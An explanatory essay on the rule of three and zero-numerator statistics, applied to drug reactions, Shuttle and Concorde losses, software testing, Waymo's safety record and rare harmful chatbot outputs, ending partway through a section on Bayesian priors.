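# What zero observed catastrophes can show about the probability of one

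## Zero observed events and the rule of three

An event that has never happened may still be possible, and the length of the record without it gives some information about how probable it is. Statisticians call this a zero-numerator problem, because the number of observed events, the numerator in the usual estimate of probability, is zero. They usually apply the rule of three. After n independent trials without the event, one can be 95% confident that its probability per trial is no more than about 3/n. Doctors use the rule for complications and side effects that have not yet been observed, and reliability engineers use similar rules. Similar reasoning enters the debate about catastrophes that nobody has observed, including one caused by a new AI system, but people disagree about whether any past exposure counts as trials. If none does, the record sets no upper limit on the risk, but that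 does not mean the risk is high.

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) did much to make the rule well known in medicine. One of its examples, which *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) also uses, concerns contrast agents, substances given to patients to make scans easier to read. An agent that has long been in use causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In the first report on a new agent, none of the 167 patients had the reaction, so the observed rate is 0/167, or zero.

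An estimate of zero is useless. It would be the same after five patients as after five million, so it ignores n, the only informative number in a record with no events. It also suggests that the new agent is safer than the old one, for which there is hardly any evidence. If the two were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. If the new agent were three times as dangerous, the chance would be 47%.

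Using an observed rate of zero in a further calculation can seriously distort the result. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) discusses the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate is taken to be 0/13,000, a positive result is certain proof of disease. The paper instead uses 1/13,000, which lowers the probability that a baby with a positive result is ill from 100% to 4.9%.

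The textbook margin of error doesn't help either. For an observed proportion q, it is roughly ±1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n), which is zero when q = 0, as if the rate were known perfectly. Jovanovic and Zalenski point out in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) that the commonly used approximate methods cannot handle a count of zero, and that clinical studies often omit the confidence interval altogether.

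### Events, exposure and failure rates

The event is the outcome of concern, which one has to define before counting. A trial is one occasion on which the event could happen, such as one patient, operation or flight. Exposure is the number of trials, or the amount of time or use, in which the event could have happened and would have been noticed.

When a study reports no harmful effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methodological framework for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Poor detection raises the upper limit on the risk. If the follow-up in the contrast-agent report would have caught only half of all serious reactions, its 167 patients provide only as much evidence as about 84 patients with full detection, and any upper limit on the risk doubles.

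The failure rate is the probability of the event per trial or, where exposure runs continuously, the expected number of events per unit of time or use. (The term comes from engineering, and it covers a patient's allergic reaction as well as a broken part.) It differs from the risk over a period, which depends on how many trials the period contains. With a failure rate of p per trial, the chance of at least one event in m trials is

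1 − (1 − p)^m.

The old contrast agent causes 1.5 reactions per 1,000 patients, so the risk to a single patient is 0.15%. A hospital that gives it to 2,000 patients a year should expect three reactions and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Quoting either percentage without saying whether it applies to one patient or to a hospital's yearly total invites confusion.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of producing the event, and that the trials are independent. (Whether real trials meet these conditions is a separate and often harder matter.) The chance that one trial passes without the event is 1 − p. The chance that n trials all do so is

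(1 − p)^n.

This chance shrinks as p grows: the more dangerous the procedure, the luckier one has to be to see nothing go wrong. At some value of p the luck required becomes implausible. Convention puts the line at 5%, so one looks for the p that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That is the exact 95% upper bound, the largest failure rate at which zero events would still have had at least a 5% chance. Taking natural logarithms instead of roots gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 2.996/n. Rounding 2.996 up to 3 gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n.

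| Trials without the event (n) | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002996% | 0.0003% |

The approximation always overestimates the exact bound, but only slightly unless n is very small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it for n above 30 but notes that even at n = 20 it gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. After a single trial without the event, however, the exact bound is 95% and the rule of three gives 300%. For the 167 patients with the new contrast agent, both methods give 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent.

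A bound like this is frequency-based, meaning that it comes only from counting events in past exposure of the same kind. The 1.8% does not depend on the chemistry of the contrast agent, and any drug with no events in 167 patients would have the same bound.

The 5% is a choice, and a different confidence level changes only the constant. Setting the chance of a clean record to 0.01 gives 99% confidence and a bound of −ln(0.01)/n, or about 4.6/n. For 99.9% confidence, the bound is about 6.9/n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) recommends the general formula for pilot studies because investigators may have good reason to depart from 95% when patients are few and safety is at stake. The contrast agent's bound rises from 1.8% to about 2.7% at 99% confidence and about 4% at 99.9%, so cutting the tolerated error fifty-fold little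 more than doubles the bound.

Most medical papers print two-sided 95% intervals, which require a different constant. A two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit after zero events solves (1 − p)^n = 0.025 and is about 3.7/n. With zero events, the interval can't err at the lower end because no rate is below zero, so most people put the whole 5% at the upper end and use 3/n. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a clinical paper on very ill hospital patients, wrongly describes 3/n as the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval and calls it conservative, although the actual two-sided limit is about 23% higher.

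When exposure is measured in time rather than trials, and events arrive at a constant average rate λ, the chance of none in a time T is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, or about 3/T. A pump that has run 1,000 hours without failing has a 95% upper bound of 3 failures per 1,000 hours. Ten identical pumps that have each run 100 hours without failing give the same bound if their failure rate does not change with age. The bound is an expected number of events, so it can exceed one. One year without an event gives a bound of three events per year, and at that rate the chance of at least one event in the following year would be 95%.

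### What the 95% refers to

The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If a statistician computes upper limits this way throughout a career, using the general formula whenever a study records events, the limit will fall below the true failure rate in no more than 5% of the studies, whatever the true rates are. This guarantee applies only to the studies taken together.

People nearly always misread the 95% as the probability that a procedure's complication rate, given its clean record, lies below the bound. Imagine 1,000 new surgical procedures, each with a true complication rate of 4% and each tried on 100 patients. About 17 of them will have no complications, by luck. The rule of three gives each of those 17 an upper bound of 3%, which is false every time, so the probability that the rate lies below the bound is zero among the clean records. If every procedure instead had a true rate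 of 0.1%, about 905 would have no complications, and the bound would be true for all of them. The clean record of 100 patients is identical in both cases, but the probability that the bound is true depends on the mix of procedures surgeons were trying, which the formula doesn't take into account. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires that information, which Bayesian versions of the bound include as a prior distribution over the rate.

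The bound is the highest plausible rate given the record, not an estimate of the rate itself, and lower rates fit the record better. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is 5% if the failure rate is 3/n, 37% if it is 1/n, and 90% if it is 0.1/n. Rates above the bound are also possible. A rate of 5/n would still produce a clean record about seven times in a thousand, so Eypasch and colleagues overstate slightly when they call the bound a good estimate of the "worst case" compatible with the data.

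*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review for drug-safety specialists, traces the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975, eight years before Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calls its ultimate origin unknown. The review also describes how drug regulators now have companies use the rule's upper bound as an estimate. Sometimes a side effect that was never recorded in a drug's trials is reported after the drug goes on the market. Reports from doctors and patients are too haphazard to yield a frequency, so under the guidance, companies calculate one as 3/n, where n is the number of trial patients. After trials on 3,000 people, the figure is 1 in 1,000, even if the effect actually occurs in one user in a million. The review acknowledges the paradox that an effect never seen in the trials can be assigned a higher frequency than it really has.

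### Comparing and combining bounds

Eypasch and his colleagues, surgeons in Cologne, wrote their note during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some surgeons were reporting series of operations without a single death or complication. They collected well-known international reports on keyhole removal of the appendix and the gallbladder. They then looked for the accident that endoscopic surgeons fear most, an injury to a major blood vessel that leads to death or the loss of a limb. None of the reports recorded such an injury, but the rule of three gave upper bounds on its risk that ranged from 0.4% to 12% per operation, depending on the report. They concluded that it was premature, or even irresponsible, to call keyhole surgery the method of choice for appendicitis if the claim rested on single studies.

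The thirty-fold spread between those bounds reflects the number of operations, not surgical skill. By the rule of three, a bound of 4 in 1,000 corresponds to a series of about 750 operations, and a bound of 12 in 100 to about 25. Eypasch and colleagues state explicitly that the larger bound of a small series does not mean a larger true risk. The surgeon with 25 operations may be the best of them all. If two systems both have clean records, ranking them by their bounds therefore only ranks them by exposure, and a new system will come last however safe it is.

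Adding bounds together can also make the total too high. Consider a machine that fails if either of two parts fails, where each part has passed 100 tests of its own. Each part has a bound of 3%, and adding the two gives 6% for the machine. But if both parts had a 3% failure rate, each would have only about a 5% chance of passing all its tests, and the chance of both doing so independently would be about 0.25%. The highest combined failure rate that gives the two records together at least a 5% chance is about 3%, half the sum. With ten such parts, the added bounds reach 30%, but the joint bound is still about 3%.

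Multiplying 95% bounds also gives an overly pessimistic result. If an accident requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each has passed 100 tests without a failure, the bound on each failure probability is about 3%, and the product of the bounds is 9 in 10,000. But the largest product that leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures in all 200 tests is about 2.2 in 10,000. An analyst who uses a 95% bound for every input to a long calculation therefore gets a more pessimistic result than a 95% bound, without having chosen how pessimistic it should be.

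In some calculations, a deliberately high value for one quantity even produces a low value for the quantity people care about. If the rule of three supplies the false-positive rate for the newborn screening test, that rate is 3/13,000, and the probability that matters to the parents, that their baby really has the disorder, is just under 2%. With the less pessimistic rate of 1/13,000, it was 4.9%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that one should be candid about everything known about a probability and leave caution to the decision. This seems right for inputs to a larger calculation, but the objection to cautious estimates is weaker when the bound is the end product and the reader knows what it means.

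### The Strathclyde criticism

Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013) criticise the rule as a practical tool in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*. Their example is a hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and begins to place low-risk patients with suspected heart attacks in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 such patients, nothing has gone wrong, and the rule of three puts the risk at no more than 3%. They argue that a manager wants to know the likely risk as well as the highest plausible one, and to compare it with the known risk of some older practice. The rule does not help with that comparison, and they add that its pessimism compounds when one combines probabilities.

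They propose a point estimate as a replacement. If x events have occurred in n trials, the estimate is the usual x/n when x is at least one, and 2/(5n), or 0.4/n, when x is zero. The zero-event estimate approximates one that Quigley and Revie had derived in an earlier paper by minimising the largest expected error. For the 100 patients without monitors, it gives 0.4%.

Quigley and colleagues apply the new formula to two cases. In the first, a national audit had put the rate of avoidable deaths among sepsis cases at 1%. One hospital changed its procedures and then had no avoidable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, and the new formula gives an estimate of 0.8%. In the second case, a hospital had seen two serious incidents with about 500 feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. It began having a radiologist check each tube's position by X-ray, and the next 125 tubes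 caused no known problems. Here the upper bound is 2.4% and the estimate is 0.32%. In both cases the upper bound is above the old rate, so it doesn't show whether the risk fell. The estimate is below the old rate, which Quigley and colleagues take as a suggestion that each change reduced the risk.

That inference is weak. If the sepsis procedures had left the risk at 1 in 100, the hospital would still have had a 60% chance of seeing no avoidable death among 50 patients. For the feeding tubes, the figure is 61%. The formula's estimate falls below an old rate r once the run without an event exceeds 0.4/r, which is 40 patients in the sepsis case. A run that long has about a two-in-three chance of occurring even if nothing has improved, so a hospital that judged its reforms this way would count most of the useless ones as successes.

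The rule of three does require a lot of data to confirm an improvement, as its critics complain. The sepsis team would need about 300 patients without an avoidable death to bring the bound under 1%. This is because 50 patients can show little about a risk of 1 in 100, and a different formula cannot extract more from them. The estimate is useful when a calculation needs a single number and both zero and 3/n would distort it, such as when budgeting for expected incidents. But it is no better than the bound as evidence that one system is safer than another, even though it looks more precise.

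### Twenty-four Shuttle flights

NASA's Space Shuttle made 24 successful flights before the loss of Challenger on January 28, 1986, according to a National Research Council committee that later audited the agency's risk assessments. With n = 24, the exact formula gives a 95% upper bound of 11.7% on the probability of failure per flight. (The rule of three, slightly out of its range here, gives 12.5%.) Before the accident, the flight record alone could not exclude a failure rate of one flight in nine.

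NASA's management put the probability of losing the vehicle and crew at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, compared these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report. He remarked that at management's figure, one could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

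Sources disagree on the official number. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, Bryan O'Connor, NASA's director of Shuttle operations some years after the accident, gave the agency's earlier estimate as 1 in 10,000. In 1982 an outside firm, J. H. Wiggins Co., used engineering judgment to estimate the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another analyst, Weatherwax, made more use of failure data and got about 1 in 35. The Wiggins and Weatherwax estimates both appear in Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett's *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA study of how much risk assessments underestimate the true risk.

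NASA returned to the question at the end of the program. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin 2011) applied the agency's most developed risk model, which incorporated thirty years of flights and both fatal accidents, to the Shuttle as it had been at earlier dates. The model gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. Hamlin's next estimate was 1 in 10, according to the 2014 conference version of the study by Benjamin and colleagues. Hamlin found no appreciable improvement over the first 25 flights, because nobody had yet addressed the main sources of risk. In a study of the Shuttle's software errors, Orr (2015) cites Hamlin's paper for a risk of 1 in 90 on a flight near the end of the program.

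The 24 clean flights are compatible with all of these numbers:

| Failure rate per flight | Origin of the figure | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management, in Feynman | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10,000 | NASA before Challenger, in the Los Angeles Times | 99.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers, in Feynman | 79% |
| 1 in 35 | Weatherwax, in Benjamin and colleagues | 50% |
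| 1 in 12 | Retrospective model, Hamlin | 12% |

The record favors the lower rates, as any clean record must, but it barely distinguishes between management's figure and the engineers', which differ by a factor of a thousand. An unbroken run was almost certain under management's figure and had a probability of about four in five under the engineers'. Feynman wrote that if the true probability were as low as 1 in 100,000, tests would yield only a string of perfect flights, from which one could infer little more than that the probability was likely below one in the number of flights so far. For 24 flights that informal limit is about 4%, and the exact formula gives it a confidence of only 64%.

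One loss was far more informative than the 24 successes. If the risk per flight were 1 in 100,000, the chance of losing a Shuttle within 25 flights would be about 1 in 4,000. At 1 in 10,000 it would be 1 in 400, and at the engineers' 1 in 100 it would be 22%. The accident therefore made the official figures very hard to defend. It moved the frequency-based bound comparatively little, from 11.7% to 17.6%, because that bound had already allowed for a dangerous vehicle.

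Hamlin's estimate of 1 in 12, or 8.3%, lies inside the 11.7% bound, but it comes from a model built with hindsight and should not be treated as the true value when judging the other estimates. Over the whole program, there were two losses in 135 flights, about 1 in 68, though that figure averages over a vehicle that changed a great deal. If the retrospective figures are right, the first 24 crews were lucky, because the chance that all of them would return was between 8% and 12%. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the actual risk just before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed engineering assessment would have predicted at the time. They attribute the underestimate largely to inadequate testing of the models and to overconfidence from earlier successes.

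The zero also depended on what NASA chose to count. No Shuttle had been lost, but hot gas had repeatedly eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which were not designed to erode. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman took the erosion as a sign that nobody understood the joint. He found similar reasoning about the main engines, where inspectors kept discovering cracks in turbine blades. NASA had at first followed the certification practice of the Federal Aviation Administration, which treats a cracked blade as a failure. It later counted only blades that had broken completely, and Feynman observed that by this definition no engine had yet failed.

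## How much exposure a low failure rate demands

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a target p takes about 3/p trials without the event. To show that the Shuttle's risk was no worse than the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, NASA would have needed 300 flights in a row without a loss. Management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have required 300,000. The program flew 135 times in thirty years. At that pace, 300 flights would take about 67 years, and 300,000 would take about 67,000 years.

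A target failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as much exposure. The table below gives the exposure a machine needs for each target failure rate per hour of operation. The last two columns assume the machine runs day and night.

| Target failure rate | Clean trials or hours (3/p) | One unit | Fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
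| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Some safety standards use the same arithmetic. An annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets out how much failure-free operation existing software needs to qualify for each of four safety levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table. The strictest level covers continuously running systems with between 1 and 10 dangerous failures per billion hours. It requires 3 billion failure-free hours at 95% confidence, or 4.6 billion at 99%. By the rule of three, 3 billion hours are enough to show a rate of at most 1 failure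 per billion hours, the stricter end of that band. Showing only that the rate is at most 10 per billion would take 300 million hours.

Daniels and Tudor reproduce the table to criticize it, and one of their objections concerns the fleet column. A million copies of a program that each run for an hour provide a million hours of exposure, but no evidence about what happens in the second hour. They imagine a program that mishandles February 29. If it started on March 1, 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on the next leap day. A thousand copies started together would collect 35 million hours without a failure, enough for an upper bound of about 1 in 12 million per hour on the failure rate, and then all fail on the same day. A larger fleet adds evidence only about conditions that vary from one unit to another.

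### The chance of passing

A test that requires zero failures often rejects systems that meet the target, so failing it is weak evidence that a system misses the target. If the target failure rate is p and the true rate is r times that, the chance of getting through 3/p of exposure without a failure is about e^(−3r). A system exactly at the target passes 5% of the time, by design. One with half the target rate still fails almost four times out of five, and one with a tenth of the target rate passes 74% of the time. A system needs a failure rate about 58 times lower than the target to have a 95% chance of passing.

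Testers can make the test more lenient by allowing one or two failures, but it then needs more exposure. If x is the number of failures expected at the target rate, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−x)(1 + x), which falls to 5% at x = 4.74. The chance of seeing at most two is e^(−x)(1 + x + x²/2), which falls to 5% at x = 6.30.

| Failures allowed | Exposure needed | Passes if exactly at target | Passes if twice as good | Passes if ten times better |
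|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 5% | 39% | 97% |

The testers have to choose the row before they start. If they plan for zero failures, see one, and then extend the test to 4.7/p hoping to see no more, a system exactly at the target has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Further extensions raise that chance more.

Daniels and Tudor say that after any failure the experiment must start again from zero. That is right if somebody has repaired the program, because the earlier failure-free hours were run on a different version. If nobody has changed anything, restarting is wrong, because any system will eventually produce a failure-free run of the required length. A system that only just meets its target will do so after about 19/p of exposure on average.

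Allowing for some failures during a test is mostly theoretical when the failures are of the worst kinds. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that a fatal failure in testing could force a company to redesign its car, and the redesign could make the earlier data obsolete.

### Concorde

The supersonic airliner Concorde began passenger service with British Airways and Air France on January 21, 1976, and had no fatal accidents for more than 24 years. On July 25, 2000, an Air France Concorde crashed just after leaving Paris and killed 113 people, four of them on the ground. By then the fleet had made roughly 80,000 flights.

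On the day before Concorde's crash, the 95% upper bound on its fatal accident rate was 3/80,000, or about 37 per million flights. Other large jets of the period had about one per million. To show that Concorde was as safe, its operators would have needed 3 million flights without a fatal accident, which would have taken about 900 years at their usual pace.

The crash raised Concorde's observed rate of fatal accidents from zero to 12.5 per million flights, so by that measure it went from the safest airliner in the world to one of the most dangerous. The evidence for either ranking was weak. If the true rate had been 12.5 per million, the chance of 80,000 flights without a fatal accident would still have been 37%. If it had been one per million, the chance of at least one fatal accident in that many flights would have been about 8%, which is too high to rule out the lower rate at the usual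 5% level.

### Testing software before it flies

Airlines accumulate flights slowly, so engineers would prefer to test on the ground. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long that would take. They took a typical requirement for a flight-control computer, a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Waiting for one failure would take 114,000 years with ten computers and 114 years with 10,000. They note that such systems are so expensive that more than ten can rarely be tested at once.

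These figures are average waits for a single failure, assuming the computer fails exactly as often as the requirement permits. They are not 95% bounds. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires 3 × 10^10 hours without a failure, or 342 years with 10,000 computers.

Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts, the first of which is the reliability growth model. Programmers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again, and record how the failure rate falls with each repair. A curve fitted to those rates predicts the failure rate of the final version, which nobody has tested for long. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the rate by about four.

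The flight computer handles ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission, so its probability of failure per input must be no more than about 2.8 × 10^−15. According to the curve, the program reaches that level after 23 repairs. But programmers have to find a fault before they can repair it, and the 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 10^14 inputs, so finding it would take 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time to find the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The model shortens the 1.14 million years of plain testing by a factor of between 2 and 25, and only if the curve still holds at failure rates around a hundred billion times lower than any in the data.

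The other shortcut, running the test faster than real life, works for systems that receive inputs slowly. A system that takes one input an hour handles only ten in a ten-hour mission, so the permitted probability of failure per input is much higher. If a test still takes a tenth of a second per input, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 32 years. At one input a day it is 1.3 years, and at one a month it is 16 days.

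A system's job determines its input rate. An aircraft's controls need at least about ten inputs a second, and engineers can't lower that rate to make testing easier. Slower systems also tend to do more work on each input, and somebody has to check whether each answer was right, which can take longer than producing it. Even on a system with one input a minute and tests a thousand times faster than real time, finding the last fault took between 19 and 66 years. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, with an argument that also allows for evidence from before the test.

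### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have a much easier benchmark to reach than flight computers, because American drivers kill people at a rate far above one in a billion per hour. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, started from the 32,719 road deaths of 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover three divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles.

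More frequent events need far less driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated 3.9 million clean miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

They regarded 275 million miles as a lower limit, since real cars will sometimes kill people. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, enough for about 96 deaths. A fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer, and one 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion. These totals are so large because the fleets' death rates are close to the human rate. A fleet ten times safer than human drivers would have a 74% chance of completing its first 275 million miles without a death.

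*Driving to Safety* concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it might be impossible to gauge their safety accurately until very many of them were on the road. Waymo appears to have the largest published mileage without a human driver, and it accumulated those miles by carrying passengers. Its total was 271.3 million miles at the end of June 2026 and was growing by about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, it would have passed the required 275 million miles in the first half of July.

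Whether those miles were free of deaths depends on which deaths are counted. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries only as a combined figure. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one more death. According to the newspaper article *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road, and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. After the period covered by the mileage figure, a man in Dallas died when a car hit him and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, police told CBS News (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

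If we count only deaths caused by the driverless car and blame the other drivers for these crashes, the record to June 2026 has zero events. The upper bound is then 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 benchmark. But the benchmark includes every road death, regardless of fault. By that count, Waymo's record has at least two deaths. The observed rate is 0.74 per 100 million miles, lower than the human rate, but the upper bound is 2.3, more than twice the human rate. So the mileage doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, nor does it suggest that they kill more.

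The comparison also has flaws that more mileage would not fix. The national death rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, so counting every death in a crash that involved a Waymo car against Waymo is slightly unfair to it. The national rate also includes freeways, country roads and snow, whereas Waymo's vehicles keep to urban roads mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes. Waymo therefore advises against using national averages and compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas.

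The definition of the event can also exclude relevant cases. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a Waymo that entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake in October 2025 and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV that tried to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. If they had died, Waymo's comparison with human drivers would not have counted their deaths, because it includes only crashes in which the Waymo made physical contact.

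Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote the 1993 argument about software, defended the RAND calculation in a December 2025 mailing-list message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He called the inference straightforward as long as the car and the way people use it do not change. Waymo is now on the sixth generation of its driving system, so its total combines miles driven by different versions.

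The same miles are much more informative about injuries. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, or about 180 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to luck, although it depends on a correction for human crashes that nobody reports to the police. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, Waymo's figures to March 2026 imply about 3 in 220.6 million miles, compared with an expected 50 for human drivers. With three such crashes, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is 0.035 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate of 0.23.

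A large reduction in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. That expectation assumes the two fall together, so it is not a frequency-based bound on deaths.

### When many people use the same system

A rate that is low enough for one user may be too high for a product with a billion of them. Suppose people will use a system M more times, and that the event is bad enough that the expected number of events over all those uses should be no more than 0.01. (When the expected number is that small, it is almost the same as the chance of at least one event, so this means a risk of about 1%.) With a failure rate of p per use, the expected number is p × M, so p must be no more than 0.01/M. Showing that with 95% confidence takes

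3/p = 3 × M/0.01 = 300M

past uses without the event. The clean record has to be 300 times as long as the future it is supposed to cover. If one accepts 0.1 expected events instead, it has to be 30 times as long. If past and future use are equal, the bound is 3 expected events.

In July 2025 OpenAI told Axios that people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. To keep the chance of the event in one day of that traffic below 1%, its probability per prompt must be below 1 in 250 billion. Showing this takes 750 billion prompts without the event, or 300 days of use. Showing the same 1% limit for a year of traffic takes 300 years. A busier chatbot needs the same 300 years, because extra traffic increases the evidence and the risk in the same proportion.

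Tests before release use far fewer prompts. If a developer tries a million typical prompts and none produces the event, the upper bound is 3 in a million. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, a rate that high would produce about 7,500 events on the first day. The true number may well be zero, but the test can't establish that. Developers can learn more from the same number of prompts by deliberately producing rare outputs and adjusting the estimate to account for this, but that requires its own assumptions.

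Growth in use lowers the ratio of past use to next year's use. If use doubles every year, all past use roughly equals next year's, so the upper bound for the coming year stays at about 3 expected events however long the clean record lasts. If use grows 10% a year, past use never exceeds ten times next year's, and the bound never falls below 0.3. A ratio of 300 to 1 would require growth of no more than a third of a percent a year for centuries.

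The event could still be very unlikely. If its probability were 1 in a quadrillion per prompt, a chatbot that receives 2.5 billion prompts a day would have only about a 1 in 1,100 chance of producing it in a year. At 1 in a trillion, the chance would be 60%, so a year without the event would be only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

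## Combining a clean record with prior evidence

The exposure figures so far assume that an analyst knows only how long a system has run without the event. Engineers who have inspected a design, or doctors who have used a similar drug, know more. In slides on driverless cars, Strigini (2021) concluded from RAND's figure of 275 million miles that assessors have to consider everything they know before the driving starts, and warned that the task may still be very hard.

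Bayesian statistics is the usual way to combine a clean record with prior evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate p. After n trials without a failure, the analyst multiplies each of these probabilities by (1 − p)^n, the chance of a clean record at that rate, and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior.

Suppose someone had initially considered the two estimates of the Shuttle's risk, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, equally likely and ruled out all others. The 24 successful flights would have lowered the probability that the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was correct only from 50% to 44%. The loss of Challenger on the next flight would have raised that probability to 99.9%.

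A posterior gives the probability that the failure rate lies below some limit. People tend to misread the ordinary 95% bound as giving this probability. The posterior limit depends on the prior, so unlike the ordinary bound, it is not frequency-based.

### Priors meant to express ignorance

The standard priors for a probability per trial are the Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) and a mean of a/(a + b). Multiplying by (1 − p)^n, the likelihood of n clean trials, adds n to the second exponent, so the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), with a mean of a/(a + b + n). Winkler and colleagues treat such a prior as equivalent to having seen a events in a + b trials.

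Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the result often choose the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which all rates from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After n clean trials, it gives a mean of 1/(n + 2) and a 95% limit of about 3/n, almost exactly matching the rule of three. Others choose the Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which puts more weight near 0 and 1. It gives a mean about half as large and a 95% limit of about 1.9/n. For the contrast agent with no reactions in 167 patients, the limit is 1.8% with the uniform prior and 1.1% with the Jeffreys prior.

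The two priors disagree most when no event has occurred, as the limits for large n show:

| Events in n trials | 95% limit, uniform prior | 95% limit, Jeffreys prior | Excess of uniform over Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.9/n | 56% |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 3.9/n | 21% |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 16.3/n | 4% |

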